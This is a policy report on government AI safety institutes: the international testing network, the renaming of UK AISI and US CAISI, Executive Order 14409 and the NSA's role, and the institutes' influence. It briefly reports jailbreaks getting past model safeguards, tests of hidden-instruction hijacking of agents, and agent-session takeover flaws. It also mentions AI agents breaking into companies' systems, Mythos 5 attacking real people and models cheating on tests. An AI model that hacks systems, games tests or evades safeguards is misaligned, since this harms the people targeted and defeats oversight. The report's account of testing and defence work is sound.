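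Testers can't score such tasks by counting refusals, because an agent that refused everything would fail many of them. An agent should refuse to find the passport, but it should ignore the hidden instruction and carry on with the user's request, and it should ask which contact the user meant.

AI judges had even more trouble in this exercise than in the second. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that they disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One of the two judges officially supported only English, which may explain some of the disagreement.

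### From joint tests to written guidance

Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise published by the network as of October 2026. Since mid-2025, the network has mainly produced advice on how to test.

In February 2026 the members published eight areas of agreement and five open questions, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should:

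- decide what they want to learn before they start
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- match the setup to the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- write headline findings that non-specialists can follow
- state how uncertain the results are and make the test realistic
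- consider different languages and cultures

Most of this is uncontroversial, which is partly why ten institutes could agree on it. Members had not settled the harder questions of whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, and how much to publish. They were also unsure how flexible a standard report template should be and how to test a whole AI product instead of just the model inside it.

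UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes answers that three members have since proposed. Singapore wrote about testing whole products. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding jailbreak methods and sensitive weapons data. France's advice, probably the most useful to governments, was to work out before testing who will use the result and which result would change what they do next.

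The network, now called NAAIMES, finished its first detailed guidance in July 2026, in time for a meeting in Seoul. *Best Practice* (2026) says evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but may prompt models differently to see the best each can do. This distinction would have helped the three teams in 2024. The guidance also says evaluators should check an automated judge against human judgments on a representative sample.

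The guidance covers automated tests of models, mostly those that use existing sets of questions. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, uplift studies, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for most of the problems peculiar to agents. It therefore barely covers tests like Zero Energy or the investigation of Mythos 5, which are the kind that worry ministers. Starting with the simplest tests is reasonable, since new evaluators will probably run those first. The members plan to work on agents next, but models are changing faster than the guidance.

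### British and American joint evaluations

AISI and CAISI also work together outside the network. They agreed in April 2024 to cooperate on testing, and published joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. Both developers provided their models before release. The institutes tested both models on biology, hacking and software development, and also tested Sonnet's safeguards.

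The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks usually got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards. They also found that o1 solved 45% of a set of public hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they tested. Both models are long out of date, but the way the institutes divided the work still matters. Each ran its own tests, and they published the results side by side. This let them test more than either could have alone, but it was a weak check on accuracy because they mostly didn't repeat each other's work.

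The two institutes have also helped Anthropic and OpenAI find and fix weaknesses in their systems, according to UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. But the next joint evaluation on NIST's list of notices came more than a year and a half after the o1 evaluation, and covered the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI.

UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, which gave defenders a little warning before anyone could download the model. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. The older Chinese model GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

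The published assessment doesn't specify which institute did which part of the work. The Last Ones is AISI's and the method for combining scores is CAISI's, so the institutes may have divided the work accordingly.

The AI Security Institute's one-line summary is that Kimi K3 trails the leading closed American models, and The Decoder ran a similar headline, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But the institutes also concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had initial access. This finding matters more to a small business or a local clinic, because a model that can get through their defenses threatens them even if a better American model exists.

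### Who runs the tests

Adan and colleagues made a table of what each member did in the network's three exercises. The report on the first exercise names only its three leaders, so the table may miss some early contributions.

| Member | Exercises it helped lead | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| UK | 3 | 3 |
| US | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
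| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and set the rules for scoring. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in this way doesn't give a country the ability to test models itself. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead part of the work. Differences in wealth don't fully explain which countries run the tests, since Canada is rich and also has no recorded runs. The public documents don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a bigger role.

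There is a good case for having one institute run all the tests, because even experienced teams can easily get different scores from the same model, as three did in the first exercise. But if Singapore's setup had a fault, it could affect the results in every language, and members who had never run the test would be less likely to notice. A sensible compromise would be for one institute to run the full test and the others to each repeat a sample. Japan and Australia did something like this in the second exercise, each in one language.

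The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, did not take part in the third exercise. The network also has no power over those developers. Its first two exercises used open-weight models, which can be tested without the developer's permission. AISI and CAISI get unreleased models through their own voluntary agreements, and network membership doesn't appear to entitle other institutes to share that access. Membership also didn't protect AISI's access when the White House reportedly asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from Britain.

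### American interests and China's absence

According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part in the network partly to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". CAISI's current mandate goes further and includes working with NIST staff to ensure American "dominance" of international standards and resisting burdensome foreign regulation.

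This could conflict with the aims of the EU, which regulates AI and belongs to the same network. NAAIMES points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. If the network agreed on what counts as a good test, European regulators could use that agreement to judge American companies. CAISI therefore has a reason to keep the guidance narrow, though no public evidence shows that it has done so. The guidance draws heavily on a NIST draft, so the United States has had plenty of influence over it without needing to obstruct the work.

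China has never been a member. Its nearest counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing bodies such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest found that the association's main job at the time was to represent China in international discussions, whereas AISI's is to test models. Some of the association's members do test models, so a technical exchange would be possible.

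China's absence from the network matters more now that Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Members can download and test these models, but they may need the developer's help to set them up properly, as when CAISI used Z.ai's prompt for GLM-5.2. Sharing cyber or weapons tests with a Chinese body would be risky, because the same material could help an attacker. Tests of whether safeguards work in Mandarin or Swahili are much less sensitive and would be a reasonable place to start, though the American mandate makes even that unlikely through the network.

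### What agreement adds

When two institutes get similar scores on a test, the agreement is stronger evidence if they worked separately. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an institute's test code has a fault that badly distorts the score. If the two institutes write their own code, the chance that both have such a fault is about one in 100, and a fault in only one would probably make their scores disagree. If they share the code, the chance that both are affected is one in ten, and their scores will agree anyway. Separate code doesn't help if the test itself is badly chosen, because both institutes will then get the same misleading answer.

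The most convincing agreement so far came from outside the network's exercises. AISI and Japan's institute each ran their own tests on GLM-5.2 and got results close to CAISI's. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 scores GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, slightly above the roughly 21% that CAISI and Japan's institute had each found. The assessment doesn't explain the difference, which is small compared with the gaps between models.

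If the British and Japanese institutes get the same test result as the American one, their agreement may not persuade people in Beijing, since Britain and Japan are American allies. A matching result from Kenya or Singapore would probably be more persuasive there, particularly if that country's own staff had run the test.

No government appears to have publicly credited a decision to one of the network's joint exercises. The exercises gave governments little to act on, because all three were mainly about methods and the reports on the second and third do not identify which model got which score. Their clearest effect has been on other testers, who can download the prompts from the second exercise through Singapore's open-source testing software, Moonshot, and run them on newer models.

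## Changes of name and mandate

AISI has changed its name once since the start of 2025, and CAISI twice. A new name does not always mean that the work has changed, and the most important American change, in June 2026, involved no new name. Each time, it helps to ask whether the written mandate, the staff and money, and the published work changed.

| Change | Written mandate | Staff and money | Published work |
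|---|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2025 | Crime added, bias and freedom of speech dropped | Both grew | Mostly continued |
| US, June 2025 | Foreign models and foreign regulation added, individual rights dropped | Budget flat | Moved to Chinese models |
| US, June 2026 (no new name) | Same text, but the NSA got the main decision | No new money | Reports on American models reportedly paused |
| US, autumn 2026 | "SI" replaced "AI" | No known change | No known change |

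### From safety to security in Britain

Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, announced the British change in Munich on 14 February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The announcement said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

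Bias had been part of the institute's work until then. Its founding document, from November 2023, listed biased outputs among the social effects it would evaluate, along with privacy harms, manipulation and damage to democracy. In early 2024 the institute published an example in which a language model gave teenagers different career advice depending on how wealthy their parents were.

Dropping freedom of speech is stranger, because it had never been one of the institute's main subjects. The timing suggests that the phrase may have been meant for the US government, though the British government gave no such reason. Three days before Kyle's announcement, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". On the day of the announcement, Vance gave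 a speech in Munich criticizing European limits on speech.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and the record mostly supports this. A research agenda from May 2025 covered crime and left out bias, but it kept the influence of AI on people, the resilience of society, and the control and alignment of autonomous systems. AISI researchers have also studied subjects that few people would call security. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, including AISI researchers, ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that about a third of the people it surveyed in the UK had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year.

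Alignment research also grew. AISI launched the Alignment Project five months after dropping "safety" from its name, and its letter to the Prime Minister in November 2026 was about humans losing the ability to oversee AI. That concern is close to what the institute's founders meant by "AI safety". The technical team grew as well, but it was already expanding before the name change, so the change can't explain much of that growth.

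The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, reasonably objected to AISI dropping bias from its work. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to choose which claims to investigate, and the model picks people with foreign names too often. Many people could wrongly lose money, but security testers would have no reason to look for the problem because no attacker is involved. Equality and data protection regulators can step in afterwards, but unlike AISI, they don't get models before release. However, this kind of bias depends heavily on how an office uses the model, which a test before release can't show well, so the loss, though real, is probably smaller than the announcement's wording suggests.

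### The American mandate, clause by clause

The American change of June 2025 was more substantial. The US AI Safety Institute's May 2024 strategy tasked it with advancing the science and practice of AI safety across risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out the new mandate. The table compares it with the old institute's founding announcement, strategy and agreements.

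| Subject | US AI Safety Institute, 2023–2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance AI safety | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Guidance | Safety, security, testing and ways to identify AI-generated content | Security guidelines and help with voluntary standards |
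| American models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Test adversaries' systems for ability, backdoors and "malign foreign influence", and track their adoption |
| Other agencies | A joint taskforce on national security testing | Joint work with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
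| Other countries | Cooperate on AI safety | Resist burdensome foreign regulation and ensure US "dominance" of standards |

"Demonstrable" could mean that CAISI should stick to dangers that a test can show, which is sensible advice for a measurement body. It could also mean that CAISI should avoid dangers nobody has demonstrated yet, such as a model escaping its operators' control. That would be circular, because somebody has to run the tests before a danger can be demonstrated. The difference mattered less in practice after the summer of 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems, because CAISI could then reasonably have treated loss of control as a demonstrable risk. CAISI has published research on models that cheat in tests, but nothing like AISI's investigation of why Mythos 5 attacked real people.

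The clauses on adversaries' systems have had the most visible effect, because nearly all of CAISI's published evaluations since then concern Chinese models. The clauses also brought back some bias testing, but only for bias toward the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

The clause on foreign regulation makes CAISI responsible for lobbying as well as testing. If CAISI found a serious flaw in an American model, a European regulator could cite the finding to justify the rules that CAISI is supposed to resist. A larger organization could give the two tasks to separate teams, but CAISI is probably too small to keep them far apart.

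Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as an end to "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", although the old institute had no power to regulate. Congress had given the institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, and CAISI got the same ceiling for 2026 even though it had taken on the study of foreign AI.

Some of the shift came before the institute was renamed. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In March, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement that omitted the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and instead asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

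Other work, such as security testing, continued. In January 2025 the Safety Institute published a method for testing whether hidden instructions could hijack an AI agent, and later that year CAISI ran tests of that kind on DeepSeek's models. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That description is accurate for the security testing, but less so for individual rights and AI-generated content, neither of which appears in the new mandate.

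### Executive Order 14409

CAISI seemed to be gaining influence in the spring of 2026. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from the administration's policy of fast innovation without guardrails. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was very good at finding flaws in software, had alarmed officials the month before.

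On 2 June, Trump signed an order that gave the central role to another agency. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, notes that the president had recently backed away from an earlier proposal. The final order gives the government up to 30 days to review a model, whereas a previous draft reportedly gave it 90.

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process that works roughly like this:

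1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) create classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and a threshold for concern.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether it is a "covered frontier model".
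4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power and water.

The developer takes part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorize a licensing system. The 30-day period ends when the model goes to the trusted partners, although several news reports described it as a review before general release. If those partners then had the model for a month before the public did, the government could have seen it two months before general release. But the order sets only a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so a developer could also offer two days.

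Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that companies could not opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the order tells the agency to run its tests regardless. This is true only for models the NSA can obtain, including those already on sale. The order gives the agency no power to demand an unreleased model, and it attaches no legal penalty to the "covered" label. A company that stays out may still fear losing government contracts or goodwill.

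The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not meet it. Biological and chemical risks remain in CAISI's mandate, but the order sets no equivalent threshold or review period for them.

### One agency sets and applies the standard

The order says that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". This is ambiguous because the previous sentence mentions both the threshold and the models that meet it. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu interprets "determination" as covering both, so that one official sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that no outsider would then have both the technical expertise and the access to catch a mistake.

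Testers make mistakes, and publication helps people find them. Japan's institute badly underrated GLM-5.3 until it corrected its settings, but it could compare its scores with others. If the NSA made a similar mistake on a secret test, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and the developer might be unable to find out why.

There are still good reasons to involve the NSA. It knows how foreign states attack networks, and it has secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Keeping the test questions secret also stops developers from training a model on them. However, the NSA carries out its own hacking operations, so it has an interest in the abilities it is measuring. An independent check would be useful even if every NSA tester were careful and honest.

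Liu wants that check to come from research centers that the government funds and outside organizations run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. But Liu would have the Defense Department designate them, and they would be less clearly independent of the NSA, which is part of that department and whose work they would be checking. Liu also suggests that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, which would be easier and would make it harder for officials to reward favored companies with early access.

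The other agencies may do little to offset the NSA's influence. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Treasury has a formal role but is not known for testing software. Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum that further expanded the NSA's role by giving its AI Security Center a part in protecting data centers and advanced AI.

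### What CAISI kept

The order doesn't mention CAISI. The Commerce Department has a say, through the director of NIST, in the design of the tests and the voluntary framework. The NSA director must consult officials from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) about the threshold, but doesn't have to consult anyone from Commerce.

CAISI's mandate did not change. The center still leads *unclassified* evaluations and holds the agreements under which developers supply their models. It also leads the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which includes experts from the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* reports that TRAINS was still expanding in May 2026. CAISI could therefore be doing much of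 the practical testing while the NSA makes the decision.

People outside the government cannot tell how the work is divided. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that some officials saw the order as duplicating CAISI's work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the order does not make clear who should do the technical work or with what resources. It also points out that the order relies on existing budgets.

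CAISI is easy to bypass because it lacks a legal basis. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that even a budget as large as AISI's might not give the center enough authority, because none of its duties are written into law. The June 2026 order supports this argument because it moved the most important decision about frontier models to the NSA without changing CAISI's mandate.

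### The framework nobody has published

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the tests and the voluntary framework. On 3 August, a few days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, a White House official said the tests were ready (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House invited Anthropic to discuss the tests the next day, and reportedly invited OpenAI and Google too.

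The official didn't say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it could publish the rules without helping attackers. These include how long a review normally takes, who sees the results and how a developer can challenge a decision.

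The secrecy makes the policy very hard to judge. The government doesn't appear to have named any covered frontier model, so outsiders can't tell how many models it has reviewed, if any. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and gave it the highest rating on OpenAI's own scale for hacking ability. It would be surprising if such a model fell below the NSA's threshold, but there is no public record of an NSA decision.

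### Did the White House stop CAISI's reports?

The claim that the White House had silenced CAISI comes from Amrith Ramkumar's Wall Street Journal story of 9 June 2026, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Journal relied on unnamed people, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. They said officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the order into effect. CAISI was expected to keep testing privately. Three months later, Cairncross's office reportedly asked developers to hold models back from British testers.

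A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which neither confirmed nor denied the pause. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded to the report with a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but asked both officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and he praised CAISI's work on Chinese models in particular.

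CAISI continued to publish assessments of Chinese models, so the Associated Press's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI on 23 July, and one of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It published these three in the 100 days after the Journal's story, a faster pace than the three evaluations of Chinese models it had published in the eight months before.

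Most likely, the pause covered only American models, or officials quickly made an exception for Chinese ones. Reports on Chinese models serve the administration's policy and reveal no weaknesses in American products. It is less likely that the White House lifted the pause, because the July assessments came out before the framework was finished and no report on an American model appeared afterward. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News says members of Congress asked why the center had stopped reporting on "certain AI systems", which also fits a partial pause.

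The pause may have changed less than it seemed to. The last American model to get its own public report from the center was OpenAI's o1, in December 2024, a year and a half before the Journal's story. CAISI reportedly wasn't allowed to publish reports on new American models after June 2026, but it hadn't been publishing them before then, when it could have. Since the o1 report, it has published scores for American models only as comparisons in its reports on Chinese ones, including in July.

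Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* says that CAISI's work "is now being censored". The word is a little strong for a government deciding what its own staff release, especially since half of the work kept appearing. But the public does lose information. Security would be a persuasive reason to pause the release of details of an attack, but a much weaker reason to pause the release of a summary of what a model can do. OpenAI publishes its own ratings of its models' hacking abilities, and AISI published the Zero Energy results without any obvious harm. If CAISI can't do the same, Americans have to rely on the developer or a foreign government for information about American products.

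### Three leaders in four months

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the US institute since February 2024, left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and dismissed them within days. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month and resigned in July.

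Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, and that one of them said everyone had understood from the outset that Fall's appointment was temporary. If so, the center had only a temporary director when the White House moved its most important decision to the NSA and reportedly told the center to stop publishing. A director with a secure position would have been better placed to contest these moves, but might not have stopped either. The center still had no permanent director in November.

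The advantage of Raman's double role is that the agencies must consult CAISI's acting head, because the order requires them to consult the director of NIST. The disadvantage is that he also runs the rest of NIST, whose work ranges from atomic clocks to building safety.

AISI also changed its leadership in 2026. It had an interim director in the middle of the year and advertised the job in June. Henry de Zoete was in the post by September. This looks more like an ordinary succession than the American turnover does.

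### "Super Intelligence"

CAISI's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, follows an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

The mandate barely changed. NIST lists the same six tasks as in June 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces the name of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. There is no sign that the change brought more money or people. CAISI doesn't appear to have published a model assessment since, but that proves little because it had gone months without publishing one before.

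The order applies "superintelligence" to anything that already counts as AI in federal law, meaning any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That includes spam filters, whereas most people who work on AI use the word for a hypothetical system that is better than humans at nearly everything. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the federal definition and finds that the State and Energy departments still use both the old and new terms, sometimes on the same page. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended on 28 November.

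This could cause misunderstandings for a body whose job is to explain technical evidence. A foreign official who reads that CAISI has evaluated "SI systems" might think that the US has tested something far beyond today's models. The reverse mistake may be more serious. If CAISI one day warned that superintelligence was close, readers used to the federal meaning could easily fail to realize that it meant something far beyond today's models. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, has said that Congress will reserve the term for models close to that level, so American laws and agencies may soon use the same words for different things.

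### Did renaming protect the work or narrow it?

Defenders of the new names say they helped protect the institutes. A new government might have closed an institute it associated with its opponents, and a name containing "security" or "innovation" gave ministers a reason to let the testing continue. Critics think the names came with a narrower view of which risks are worth measuring.

Events in 2025 seem to support the view that the new names protected the institutes. Biden's order was gone and Lutnick plainly disliked the old institute, yet the center kept its place in NIST and its budget. By May 2026 it had agreements with five developers, up from two. In Britain, research on persuasion and alignment continued, and the budget is growing. But we can't tell from the record what would have happened under the old names. The US institute had already survived more than four months of the new administration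 by June 2025, so officials may have renamed it because they had decided to keep it, rather than kept it because it had a new name.

In 2026, the White House gave the main decision to the NSA and reportedly stopped some of CAISI's reports, even though the administration had itself chosen CAISI's name and written its mandate. A more acceptable name may have helped the center survive, but it didn't give it any power to defend its role.

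Both governments dropped subjects, as critics say. Britain mostly dropped only bias, and AISI went on studying other social effects. The United States dropped more, removing individual rights, public safety as a separate concern, and AI-generated content from the mandate. Biosecurity and chemical weapons remain in CAISI's mandate, but its published assessments are mainly about hacking, software, science, mathematics and, in some cases, Chinese propaganda. It may well be testing for weapons risks in private, since secrecy about those is easier to justify.

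The change of name explains only part of this narrowing. The executive order that limited the 30-day review to hacking was a response to Mythos, and it would probably have been much the same if CAISI had still been called the AI Safety Institute. The wish to beat China has also shaped the published work more than the word "innovation" has. A law that listed the risks CAISI must measure and gave it the right to publish its findings would do much more to bring back the lost subjects than restoring the old name would.

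## Which decisions the institutes have influenced

Governments often credit the institutes with influence without naming a decision that changed. When AISI released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* addressed how ministers would use it. The factsheet said the report would "inform policy decisions" and that AISI's work helps companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions", but gave no example of either.

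An institute has clearly influenced a decision if the decision came after its finding, the people who made the decision cited the finding, and they would probably have decided differently without it. Dates and citations are both easy to check, but citations prove less because politicians like to quote evidence for things they already wanted to do. The hardest part is judging what they would have decided without the finding.

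A case counts here as shown if there is good evidence on all three points. It is plausible if the timing fits and the finding bears on the decision, but there is little evidence that the decision depended on it. It is unsupported if no public evidence connects the finding to the decision, or if something else explains the decision better.

This standard will miss some influence. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), the sociologist Carol Weiss argued that research seldom settles a particular decision and more often slowly changes how officials think about a problem. A minister who has heard for two years that AI hacking skills are doubling every few months may make a dozen choices differently without ever citing AISI. Private briefings also leave little public evidence. So "unsupported" means only that outsiders have no good reason to believe the claim yet.

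The British government has done little to make AISI's influence on decisions easier to assess. In its annual report for 2025 to 2026, DSIT placed AISI's work under an outcome called "technology you can trust". The only key indicator for that outcome is the percentage of adults who say they came across potentially harmful content or behavior online in the past four weeks. That percentage could stay the same whether AISI achieved a great deal or nothing.

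### Flaws that developers fixed

The best evidence of influence comes from security flaws that developers fixed after the institutes reported them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) gives an unusually specific account. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. A skilled attacker could have combined them with other techniques to take over the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day of getting the report. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these led to engineering fixes.

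Anthropic published a similar account the same month, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Most of the weaknesses it described needed only a repair, but one was serious enough that Anthropic restructured part of its safeguards, because a narrow patch would not have fixed the underlying problem.

These cases meet the standard because the fixes followed the reports and the companies credited the institutes. OpenAI fixed its flaw in a day, so it would probably have done so earlier if it had known about it. Without the institutes, someone else, possibly a criminal, might have found the same flaws a few months later.

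The accounts come from companies that benefit from looking cooperative, and each company chose which flaws to describe. Neither has published a list of the reported flaws it chose not to fix, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the institutes' reports led to a change. It would also help if developers disclosed how many of the reported flaws their own testers had already found. If AISI reported 12 flaws and the developer already knew about nine, AISI's distinct contribution would be three, which could still be very valuable.

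Larger totals have been reported, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because the statements all trace back to the AI Security Institute (AISI) or its parent department and probably describe many of the same flaws. In December 2025, AISI wrote that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. A government press release that month, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), credited the institute with helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use. In March, Narayan's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put the total at "a large number". Cavanaugh and Camilleri then cited the department's annual report for "dozens" in arguing that AISI has been highly effective.

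AISI's December post also mentions 62,000 vulnerabilities from a public contest, run with the security company Grey Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. The figure counts successful attacks, many of which must have exploited the same weakness. Comparing it with the "dozens" would give a badly distorted idea of where AISI's useful work lies.

It is plausible that the institutes have improved safeguards in general, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the individual fixes. UK AISI needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, which is consistent with developers learning from its reports. But this compares only two models on certain kinds of malicious request, and developers have their own reasons to improve safeguards, including bad publicity and customers who demand better ones.

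### Releases

No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed, cancelled or restricted a release because of an institute's test. This is notable after three years and more than 30 tested models, because the main argument for testing before release is that the developer can still change its plans if the result is bad.

OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the "Critical" cyber rating and tighter safeguards just after AISI's Zero Energy test, but it would very likely have given the same rating without the test. It had already been unable to rule out the Critical level for the previous model. AISI also ran the test with the safeguards switched off, so the public version would have had tighter safeguards than the tested one whatever the result. The test was still useful because it gave outsiders a reason to believe the rating.

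Developers known to have held back a model in 2026 usually did so because of their own assessments. Z.ai, for example, decided on its own to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and CAISI published its evaluation afterward.

Nothing obliges a company to respond to a worrying result. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". An institute might have privately persuaded a developer to wait a week, and the developer would have little reason to announce it. A government that wants the public to believe this happens could ask a developer for permission to describe one case.

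### Governments after Mythos Preview

AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is the test most likely to have influenced a government. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Within two months, CAISI had signed three more testing agreements with developers, and President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The order gave formal roles to the Treasury and two cyber agencies, so American financial and security officials evidently took the threat seriously.

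The order responded to Mythos, but not necessarily to AISI's blog post about the model. American officials had at least two sources that were easier to consult. Anthropic had itself announced the model's skill at finding software flaws, and officials could question the company directly. CAISI also had a testing agreement with Anthropic and may well have run its own private tests.

AISI could still plausibly have contributed independent confirmation, which Anthropic couldn't. A company that announces its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising it, so a skeptical official might have doubted the claim until AISI's result, which came within weeks, supported it. But no White House or Treasury statement appears to credit AISI's test, and raising the grade would take something like a memo or an official's testimony.

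The order gave the National Security Agency the main decision about frontier models and did not mention CAISI, which is odd if CAISI's private tests shaped the order.

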